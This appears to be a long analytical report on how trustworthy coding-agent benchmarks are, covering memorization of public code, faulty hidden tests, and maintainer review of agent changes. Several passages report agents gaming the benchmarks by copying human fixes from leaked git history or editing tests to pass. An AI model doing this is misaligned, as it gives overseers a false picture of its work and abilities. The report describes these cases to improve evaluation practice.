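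Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much such knowledge adds to an agent's score. Their software disguises a repository without changing what the code does. It rewords the ticket, renames the project's files, classes and functions, reorders the code within files and rewrites code near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite` throughout. An agent that works purely by reading the code should score nearly as well on the disguised repository as on the original.

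On the 500 Verified tasks, GPT-5.1 fell from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Renaming caused most of the drop, whereas rewording the ticket lowered scores by at most two points. The agents also took more actions. DeepSeek, whose score fell least, took twice as many and used over 80% of the extra ones to explore the code. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix. A tight limit on steps would therefore penalise an agent more on unfamiliar code than on a well-known project.

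Misleading names may make code harder for anyone to follow. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.27%. This is good evidence that the disguise alone does not make tasks unsolvable, but it comes from one model that solved only 19 tasks. A loss proportional to the one on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which is easy to miss in a set this small.

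At face value, familiar names and layouts account for between 6 and 11 points of each of the three models' Verified scores. The models still solved most of the tasks they had solved before the names and layouts were changed. The figure could also understate the effect of memorization, because a model that has memorized the idea behind a fix can still use it after every name has changed.

### Public and commercial code in SWE-bench Pro

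*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison, with tasks in three sets: 731 public tasks from 11 open-source repositories, 858 held-out tasks from 12 others, and 276 tasks from 18 private startup codebases. The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench, and their reference solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. The startups' code stays private, but Deng and colleagues published the scores.

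| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

The public scores in this table come from runs with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. The same paper gives Claude Sonnet 4 a public score of 42.7%, but Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard lists that score among runs with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. Comparing it with the model's 9.1% on commercial code could therefore overstate the drop. Scale AI's own comparison of public and commercial code uses the lower public score for Claude Opus 4.1, as the table does.

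Scale AI presents the drop as evidence that private, previously unseen code gives a more realistic measure of how well agents generalise. That may be right, but memory is only one possible cause of the drop. Deng and colleagues chose public repositories with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms, because they expected companies to avoid training on them. If companies did avoid them, the models had seen neither the public nor the commercial code, and the drop must have another cause. But OpenAI's probes suggest that models were sometimes trained on the public code, in which case memory could explain part of the drop.

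Difficulty is a plausible alternative explanation. In some of the 11 public repositories, every model failed more than 90% of the tasks, while in others certain models solved over half. Deng and colleagues suggest that complexity, documentation and the type of problem may all contribute. With so much variation, a different mix of codebases could easily change the average by several points.

Chance could also explain Opus 4.1's gap. If every task counts as an independent trial, the 95% interval for that gap is about −0.5 to 10 points, which includes zero. The interval for GPT-5's larger gap, at high effort, is about 5 to 15 points. Both intervals should be wider, because tasks from the same codebase tend to be similarly difficult.

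Most of the 2025 models therefore did worse on this sample of commercial code, but the scores do not show why. Researchers could investigate by giving both sets to skilled newcomers. If the newcomers' results fell as much as the agents' did, difficulty would be the likely explanation. If only the agents' results fell, the likely explanation would be their familiarity with public code. The commercial scores also predate the rise in public scores to 80.3%, so they cannot show whether the later models closed the gap or improved mainly on public code.

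### CursorBench

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, tests models on its own engineers' work. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes CursorBench, a private benchmark that takes tasks from real sessions between these engineers and coding agents. The median task requires 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two public SWE-bench sets. Task descriptions are also shorter, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks.

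Cursor argues that public benchmarks can make very different models look alike. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although Cursor says the two are further apart on broader tests such as Terminal-Bench. Its report has no CursorBench scores for that pair, but it compares other models on CursorBench and SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set that covers nine programming languages. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex are one point apart on the public set (73.8% and 74.8%) and almost 11 points apart on CursorBench (48.4% and 59.1%). GLM-5 and GPT-5.2 differ by 1.4 points on the public set and about 14 on CursorBench.

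One would expect this pattern if memory had pulled the public scores together, but one would also expect it from harder and vaguer tasks. In one published example, an engineer complains that a job reports failure after its second and third attempts succeeded, and asks the agent to look at the logs and fix it. The logs contain unrelated warnings. The real cause is a bug in a build tool, which translated the code in a way that left an error from an earlier attempt uncleared. An agent could fail this task even if unfamiliar code put it at no disadvantage.

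Cursor also has a stake in the result. Its Composer 2 scored 61.3%, ahead of every competitor in the table except GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. Cursor trained Composer 2 to work in the same harness as the benchmark, and used its internal codebase to choose the underlying model and track the training. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* points out that outsiders cannot inspect the tasks or rule out a selection that favours the company's agent. This is a greater risk for Composer 2's rank than for the gaps between other companies' models.

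### Karpathy's nanochat

Familiarity with public code can also hurt an agent's performance. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told Patel that coding agents had been of little use to him on nanochat, a small codebase for training and running a chatbot from scratch. He had written his own routine for combining results from several processors during training, but the models kept trying to use the standard component from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. He thought they misread his code because they had learned from so many examples of the usual approach. He found them more useful for boilerplate, the kind of code that appears in thousands of projects.

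Nanochat was written in Python with common tools, so the language was familiar to the models and only the design was unusual. A private codebase full of ordinary web pages may be an easier test than nanochat, even if the model has seen neither.

By late January 2026 Karpathy had changed his mind about agents in general. The blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* quotes him as writing that they had "crossed some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025". He called the change the biggest to his coding workflow in two decades. In November he had written about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote about 80% of it.

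He had recently complained about agents, so this is better evidence of progress than another endorsement from a company that sells them. It also makes his October account a poor guide to the agents of 2026. But the January statement is about his everyday work. He did not give old and new agents the same task in nanochat, so we can't tell from his change of mind how much of the improvement extends to unusual designs. Nanochat has been public since October 2025, so it is no longer a safe choice for testing models trained after that.

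### How to check that a codebase is novel

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a model's exposure to a solution before the test from exposure during it. A tester needs to check for both.

Before the agent sees the repository, the tester checks what the model remembers of it. The tester gives the model a ticket and asks which file needs to change, as Liang and colleagues did, then removes a function and asks the model to reproduce it. A more thorough version has a second model question the first persistently, as OpenAI did. Chen and colleagues used human experts, who revealed each Verified ticket piece by piece and recorded what the model added. Every model they tested recalled something specific in over 65% of tasks, and details of the patch or its tests in over 18%. The 65% includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which familiarity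 with the project could explain.

The probes therefore need a baseline from tasks that the model cannot have seen. A model that names the right file in a private codebase half the time may be good at guessing from conventional names. If a model reproduces a distinctive function from a codebase word for word, the tester should drop that codebase. Finding no memorized code is weaker evidence that the model has not seen the codebase, because different questions might have revealed some. MirrorCode, a benchmark of much longer tasks, also includes a check for memorization.

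Next, the tester checks when the codebase became public, if it ever did, and when the fix, its discussion and any documentation of it first appeared. All of these dates should be after the model's release. The `edit_only` case shows why checking only the date of the fix is not enough. The tester also has to repeat the check for every new model, since a task that was safe in March may be in the training data of a model released in September.

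Exposure during the test often comes from git, which stores a project's history. Resetting a repository to an old version changes the files the agent sees, but later versions can remain in storage, where the agent can find the fix with an ordinary command. CAIS found that the original SWE-bench Pro setup left this history accessible to agents. In its own runs, it moved the history to a hidden location, gave the agent a new history with a single entry, and restored the original only for grading. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on a model for scientific work, also reports modifying the benchmark's official files so that agents could not find answers in the git logs. Deleting the old history from the agent's machine would be safer than hiding it.

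The agent should also work without network access, apart from its connection to the model. CAIS blocked five GitHub addresses and warned that its measures might be incomplete. Copies of the code exist elsewhere, and the agent could download a later release containing the fix from a public package index. Installing the project's dependencies beforehand removes most legitimate reasons to go online. Reading a sample of the agent's logs can catch remaining leaks, including references to later versions of the software.

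Finally, the tester keeps some tasks back, as Deng and colleagues did with 858 tasks to detect models too well adapted to the public set. If a new model gains 20 points on the published tasks but only 5 on similar held-out ones, its developers may have tuned it to the published tasks or trained it on them. The held-out tasks need to match the public ones in difficulty, or the comparison will have the same problem as the one between public and commercial code. Running a hosted model on a held-out task gives its developer the ticket and the code, so a careful tester replaces each task after one round of testing.

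## Checking that the tests accept right answers and reject wrong ones

Even on a codebase the model has never seen, a score means little if the hidden tests reject working code or accept code that still has the bug. Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro have found many tests with each of these flaws.

### How bad tests distort a score

Tests can reject a correct change (a false rejection) or accept a wrong or incomplete one (a false acceptance). SWE-bench and its successors are prone to both errors because they reuse tests that a developer wrote for one particular fix. The tests may call new functions from that fix by name, so a working solution that uses other names fails. The developer also had little reason to test for mistakes that only a different approach would make, so a solution with such a mistake can still pass.

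This causes little trouble in the original project. If a colleague's change fails because a function has the wrong name, somebody notices and renames it. OpenAI points out that issues and pull requests often come out of long discussions between maintainers and contributors. An agent on a benchmark has to pass the same tests but can't ask anyone for clarification.

Suppose a share q of an agent's changes is really correct, the tests reject a share r of the correct ones, and they accept a share a of the wrong ones. The agent's score is then

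q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a

Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct changes and accept 20% of wrong ones. Engineers who are right 80% of the time would score 76%, and an agent that is right 74% of the time would score 71.8%. The measured gap would be 4.2 points instead of the real 6, so the agent would pass a 5-point non-inferiority margin that it should fail. If the tests reject a fraction r of correct changes and accept a fraction a of wrong ones, and both rates are the same for engineers and agent, the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by 1 − r − a, which makes parity easier to claim.

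The error rates may also differ between the agent and the engineers. A model that has memorized the original fix may use the function name that the tests require, while a human newcomer has to guess it. Overly strict tests would then lower the engineers' score more than the agent's.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task separately, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour the description never mentioned. The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

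One task with overly strict tests, pylint-4551, comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a codebase's classes. In the ticket, a user complains that this program ignores type hints, the labels Python programmers use to mark a value as, say, a string. The user wants the diagrams to show those types.

The human who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The ticket does not mention that name, but the hidden test file imports the function. If the function doesn't exist, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file. An agent could therefore produce exactly the diagram the user wanted and still fail because it gave its function a different name or didn't add one.

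The tests for sympy-18199 cover more than the ticket does. In SymPy, a package for symbolic mathematics, the function `nthroot_mod` is meant to find whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The ticket gives the case a = 17 × 17, n = 5, p = 17. Since 17 divides a exactly, x = 0 is a solution, but the function does not return it. A sound fix adds 0 to the solutions returned.

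However, the original pull request resolved three issues with this function and also made it work when p is not a prime number. SWE-bench took its task description from only one of the issues but its tests from the whole pull request. OpenAI saw models repeatedly make the fix described in the task and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 had trouble with. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark, which makes the problem look more than three times as large. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, so 16.4% is a minimum. Few of those 362 can have tests that reject nearly everything, because o3 passed them consistently. Some of their tests are likely to be too weak, though, and an audit of tasks that a model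 fails will mostly miss those.

### Wrong changes that pass

To recheck patches, or code changes, that had passed, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and regraded the patches of the 30 top-ranked agents. Their software first wrote tests for relevant parts of the code that the existing tests never ran. It then generated plausible but wrong patches and used the ones that still passed to find further gaps in the tests.

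The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the earlier tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

Tests written with the reference solution in view can easily become too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of how researchers judge software fixes, reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks before its main evaluation and found 53 whose new tests were tied to the reference solution's behaviour. The team revised or removed those tests, and the 19.78% comes from the revised set. The review cautions that the figure still depends on the new tests being right.

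Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified that found an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. It also cites a manual check of 251 patches that SWE-agent produced with GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed. The three studies used different agents and methods, so they do not show that the problem has grown. I would treat 8% to 20% as a plausible range for the share of passes that should have failed.

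### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that was supposed to avoid these faults. The audit contradicted Deng and colleagues' description of every task as human-verified, with enough added context to make it solvable.

An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, agents built on Codex ran the tests, searched the repository and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

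The reviewers sorted the faults into four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** require details of an implementation that the task description does not give.
- **Underspecified descriptions** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an engineer could not reasonably infer.
- **Weak tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete change can pass.
- **Misleading descriptions** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

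The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of the last kind from the Open Library project. The description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed.

The two reviews differed most over weak tests. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so for 4.1%. The engineers also more often found several faults in one task. They formed a first judgement on their own but could then consult the filter's analysis, which may have made them more willing to call a task broken. However, neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts would miss any faults there.

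Developers outside OpenAI had found similar problems. One of them used Claude to examine 100 random tasks and published the results the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users were supposed to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. A task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had a test that was wrong. It checked whether 3 is "not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expected the answer "false". The project later corrected this mistake, but the benchmark kept the old test, so an agent could pass only by repeating the error.

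Another developer audited the whole set and concluded that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, because the ticket was ambiguous or the tests required particular names. This estimate doesn't count weak tests, which make a task easier to pass. Without the weak-test tasks, OpenAI's figures are 23.3% in the agent-assisted review and 24.7% in the engineers' review, close to the top of the developer's range. The developer gave few details of the method, but the agreement makes it less likely that OpenAI's result is due only to its own procedure.

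### Answers copied from the commit history

An agent can also pass without solving the task. SWE-bench Pro's original setup left each project's git history accessible, so an agent could find the commit (the saved change) with the human fix and copy it.

The Decoder reports that some models did so, and that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, therefore dropped SWE-bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents in June 2026. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* confirms the removal but gives no reason. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the data company Datacurve, replaced it. After the switch, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index.

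Datacurve had looked for copying in its own audit. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* says that the company marked runs "CHEATED" when an agent passed by reading the answer, and that Claude models had done this. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, so it had an interest in the finding, but anyone can check that the history was there.

CAIS hid the history in its own runs. It warns that the history may still be visible in the official copies of the benchmark for Harbor, a program that runs agent benchmarks. Copying the fix from the history is especially useful on tasks with overly strict tests, because the copied fix has all the names the tests expect.

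### What a score of 80.3% implies

If a share b of the tasks is broken, an agent can earn at most 1 − b on the sound ones. A score of S must therefore include at least S − (1 − b) from broken tasks. For the top score of 80.3% that OpenAI cites, this gives:

| Estimate of broken tasks | Share broken | Most an agent can earn on sound tasks | Least it earned on broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted review | 27.4% | 72.6 points | 7.7 points |
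| OpenAI's overall estimate | 30% | 70 points | 10.3 points |
| Engineers' review | 34.1% | 65.9 points | 14.4 points |

Weak tests may be part of the explanation, since an agent can pass them with incomplete work, but the engineers named them as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. Even if the agent passed all of those, at least 5 points (about 36 tasks) came from tasks with a different main fault.

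The model might have memorised the solutions to those tasks or copied them from the commit history. It could also have guessed a required name from the conventions in the surrounding code. Such details sometimes appear in the list of requirements that the benchmark adds to each task, which can describe the reference solution. Some tasks may have had weak tests as a second fault, or been less broken than the engineers thought.

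This calculation does not show which explanation is right, so it does not prove that the model cheated. It also gives only the minimum number of broken tasks the agent passed, because it assumes that the agent solved every sound task. If the agent instead passed every broken task, it earned the remaining 46.2 points on sound ones. By the engineers' count, an agent that scored 80.3% could therefore have solved anywhere from 70% to 100% of the sound tasks.

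A second-hand leaderboard for Deng and colleagues' benchmark lists a still higher score of 93.0%, which Anthropic reported for its own Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If that score covers the same 731 tasks, the model passed at least about four-fifths of the tasks the engineers judged broken, and those passes account for at least 27.1 percentage points of its score. An agent can therefore pass a broken task, but a pass or a failure is poor evidence of whether it did the work.

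### What saturation in 2025 showed

By the end of 2025 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were around 80%, and OpenAI gives 80.9% as the best result. If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points higher. With so little room left, a small lead could easily be due to luck or the harness, and further progress would barely raise scores.

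A score this high showed that agents could usually pass the tests for small, clearly described fixes in a dozen popular Python projects. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that experienced engineers could complete around 90% of the tasks in under an hour. It adds that choosing clear issues with well-defined solutions leaves out much of the messiness of ordinary engineering work. A high score on such tasks is little evidence that agents could make a week-long change to an undocumented private system.

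Within that narrow range, the score could understate what agents can do. An agent that scored 80.9% without passing any faulty task would have solved almost 97% of the sound ones. The benchmark also has few hard tasks on which a stronger agent could outscore weaker ones.

The 80.9% score could also overstate the models' ability. If between 8% and 20% of passing changes were wrong, the real figure would be about 65% to 75%. Passes on tasks that skill alone could hardly solve also inflate a score. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the whole rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. Nobody has measured all of these errors on the same set of runs, so we can't tell whether 80.9% was too high or too low overall.

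### Checks to run before trusting a test set

The easiest check is to run the tests before and after the human fix, as Jimenez and colleagues did when they built SWE-bench. Repeating this several times on a fresh machine catches tests that fail at random. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* warned in 2024 that a badly set-up environment can make tests fail regardless of the solution. But pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 passed this check because their tests match the reference solution.

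To find overly strict tests, engineers who have not seen the fix should go through the tests line by line and check whether the ticket or the existing code supports each requirement. They would flag the import of `get_annotation`. Having two or three engineers solve the task independently also helps. If the tests reject a solution that a maintainer considers correct, the tests need to change.

Testers can find weak tests by running them on changes known to be wrong, such as half-finished fixes, failed attempts by older models or deliberately damaged copies of the reference solution. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates a set of tests by running it on both correct and incorrect patches for the same issue.

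Companies can apply many of these checks to their own code. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks that the data company made from its own merged pull requests. Each task's tests had to fail without the real fix and pass with it. The task then had to pass 11 automatic checks and a review that looked for ways to break it. One agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts, so at most three can be impossible to pass. This result doesn't show whether the tests also accept wrong answers. Snowflake reused the tests that came with the pull requests, and it was also testing its own agent.

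Another option is to write new tests that check only what the software does. Epoch AI reports that DeepSWE's 113 tasks have hand-written tests of this kind, which should accept any implementation that behaves correctly. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has an agent follow expert instructions to write tests adapted to each submitted solution. This allows shorter and more natural tickets, but the agent can make mistakes, and its tests may be harder for one solution than for another to the same ticket.

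Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes precautions against cheating, such as blocking the network and removing later git history. The tester also has to catch agents that cheat anyway. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Artificial Analysis has a second agent read the full log of every passing attempt, and scores the attempt zero if the first agent edited the tests or obtained the reference solution. An agent that searches for the solution, fails to find it and then does the work itself keeps its score.

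Finally, engineers should judge random samples of passing and failing changes without knowing the test results. This shows how often the tests accept wrong changes and reject right ones. The samples must be fairly large. Even if engineers judge all 50 changes in a sample of passes to be correct, the true share of false acceptances could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence, which is more than a 5-point margin for parity.

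The tester should repair or remove faulty tasks before seeing how the agent and the engineers score. Someone who reviews only the agent's failures will find tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient, so every correction will raise the agent's score. Even an accurate set of tests checks only behaviour, and a maintainer may still refuse a change that passes them all.

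## Grading changes as a maintainer would

An agent could pass the hidden tests for the Django username bug by adding 60 lines of validation code and leaving the two faulty regular expressions in place. The maintainers would have to look after those 60 lines for years, and anyone who reused one of the expressions elsewhere would bring the bug back. A maintainer would probably reject the change and ask for corrected expressions instead.

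### What review adds to tests

Reviewers look at how a change works as well as what it does. They check whether it touches files unrelated to the request, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether the next person can read it. They think about side effects that no existing test covers, such as a slower page or a change to an error message that other programs depend on. They also expect the author to add tests that would catch the same bug if it returned.

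Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, split this judgement into six questions for a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, and gave each question a check that software can run:

| Criterion | What a reviewer asks | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Does the change solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a language model adapts if the solution uses different names |
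| Regression safety | Does it break anything that worked? | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Cleanliness | Does it build and pass the project's style checker? | The project's own build and style commands |
| Useful tests | Would the new tests have caught the bug? | The agent's tests run on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits on which files, how many lines and which parts of a file may change |
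| Code quality | Does it fit the codebase, and can colleagues read it? | A language model compares the change with a written criterion |

Code quality and documentation are the hardest of these to grade automatically. Documentation is free text, so it is hard to write a test for its quality (METR, 2025). AI developers also train models with rewards that a program calculates, and METR thought this might make models better at work that programs can score than at other work. Test scores would then overstate how useful an agent is in practice.

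### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR measured how much maintainer review changes results on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one from Sphinx, a documentation generator; and one from pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents wrote for tasks drawn from 95 of the benchmark's 500. The agents ran on five models from mid-2024 to late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

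The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted it or asked for revisions. METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes.

The maintainers thus refused about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. METR treats this as noise in the reviewing. On average the maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that many refusals were over small points. To allow for the noise, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

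adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, dividing by the 68% acceptance rate for human-written changes gives an adjusted rate of 50%, meaning the model's changes are accepted half as often. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests.

Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% interval of about 19 to 29 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' changes passed the tests and that maintainers would accept about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers accepted roughly two in five of the agents' changes that had passed the tests, compared with two in three of the human changes.

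METR's interval doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 human changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. At 54% the gap would be about 16 points, and at 80% it would be about 29. The gap is very likely real, but the standard error understates the uncertainty in its size.

It also varied a lot between projects: 18.3 points on scikit-learn, 23.3 on Sphinx and 43.1 on pytest. Pytest may have conventions that are hard for agents to follow, or its reviewer may have been unusually strict about the kinds of mistakes agents make. The study can't separate these explanations because only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes.

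### Why the maintainers refused changes

The maintainers chose a main reason for each change they rejected. Some changes did not fix the issue or had a bug of their own, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's standards. All three problems occurred in changes that had passed every hidden test.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the acceptance rate, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

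Better tests would catch some of these changes. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, about a fifth of the previously passing patches failed. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about three-fifths of the passing changes they saw. The two studies used different agents and tasks, but the difference in rejection rates is big enough that better tests alone would probably still pass some changes that maintainers would reject.

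The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments greatly affects METR's own measure of progress, the time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work, but about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are rough, partly because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks.

METR also compared how fast maintainers' acceptance and test scores were rising. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the trend was reversed. The study is therefore good evidence that test scores overstated the share of mergeable changes, but weak evidence that the overstatement was growing.

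### What METR's result leaves open

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. The 47 human fixes were the versions the projects finally merged, so to reach an adjusted rate of 100%, an agent's first drafts would have to match finished work. METR thinks that better instructions would fix many of the problems with style and project standards. That is plausible, since an agent can easily follow a convention once it has been told what it is. Better instructions are less likely to help with changes that did not fix the issue, because an agent that believed its fix worked needs to discover that it doesn't.

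The reviewing was also somewhat artificial. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the system that automatically builds a project and runs its checks on every proposed change. Instead, METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. Because the issues were old, a maintainer might have recognised a human fix from the project's history. A maintainer might also have guessed from a change's style that a model had written it. Either would probably have widened the gap.

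Other choices favoured the agents. METR removed the agents' leftover debugging files before the review, and it asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any. Many projects would normally refuse a bug fix without a test.

METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the hidden tests. It had them review 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. But it did not choose those changes at random, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks. If maintainers would have accepted any of the failing changes, the real gap is smaller.

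Finally, the study used one harness and no model later than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the human fixes in the sample were small, averaging about 17 changed lines. For an earlier study, *Research Update* (2025), METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 issues that had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. The human changes in that study averaged more than 500 lines, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

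### FrontierCode

FrontierCode, which Cognition launched in June 2026, covers newer models and was designed to measure whether a change is mergeable. More than 20 maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's general guidelines on testing and style, and has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

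For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks some as blockers, meaning that failing one is serious enough to stop a merge. Blockers cover correct behaviour and can also cover speed or scope. (ExpertCrowd-SWE also uses blockers.) Other criteria, such as readability, only affect the score. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns the combined weight of the criteria it meets, so a change that misses only style criteria worth a fifth of the total would score 80%.

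Running the agent's own tests on the old code is a simple and useful check. If the agent fixes a bug and adds a test for it, that test should fail on the old code. A test that passes on both versions would not have caught the bug. To check scope, the grading software can reject a change that edits a forbidden file or exceeds a set number of lines.

Lu and colleagues ran each model five times on every task at each available level of reasoning effort, and reported results from the level that scored best. Claude Opus 4.8 came first, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. Because each set contains the smaller one, these figures imply roughly 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. The 13.4% has attracted the most attention, but if Cognition ranked the tasks by how often models failed them, that score is low partly because of the ranking.

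Most of the lost points come from failed blockers. Cognition later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 cleared every blocker in 57.6% of attempts on the 150 tasks and scored 53.8%. Changes that cleared the blockers therefore earned about 93% of the available weight on average. The model lost 42.4 points to failed blockers and 3.8 to the non-blocking criteria. How fair the score is depends almost entirely on which criteria the maintainers chose as blockers.

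### Scores for later models

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October and compared models on it and on version 1.1, a revision of the original:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
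| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Version 2.0 draws on 55% more repositories, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If a ticket describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both without being asked. Scores for the six models in the table span about 11 points on version 1.1 and 28 on version 2.0.

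In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*全球最强 AI 模型*). The comparison does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released a week later (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

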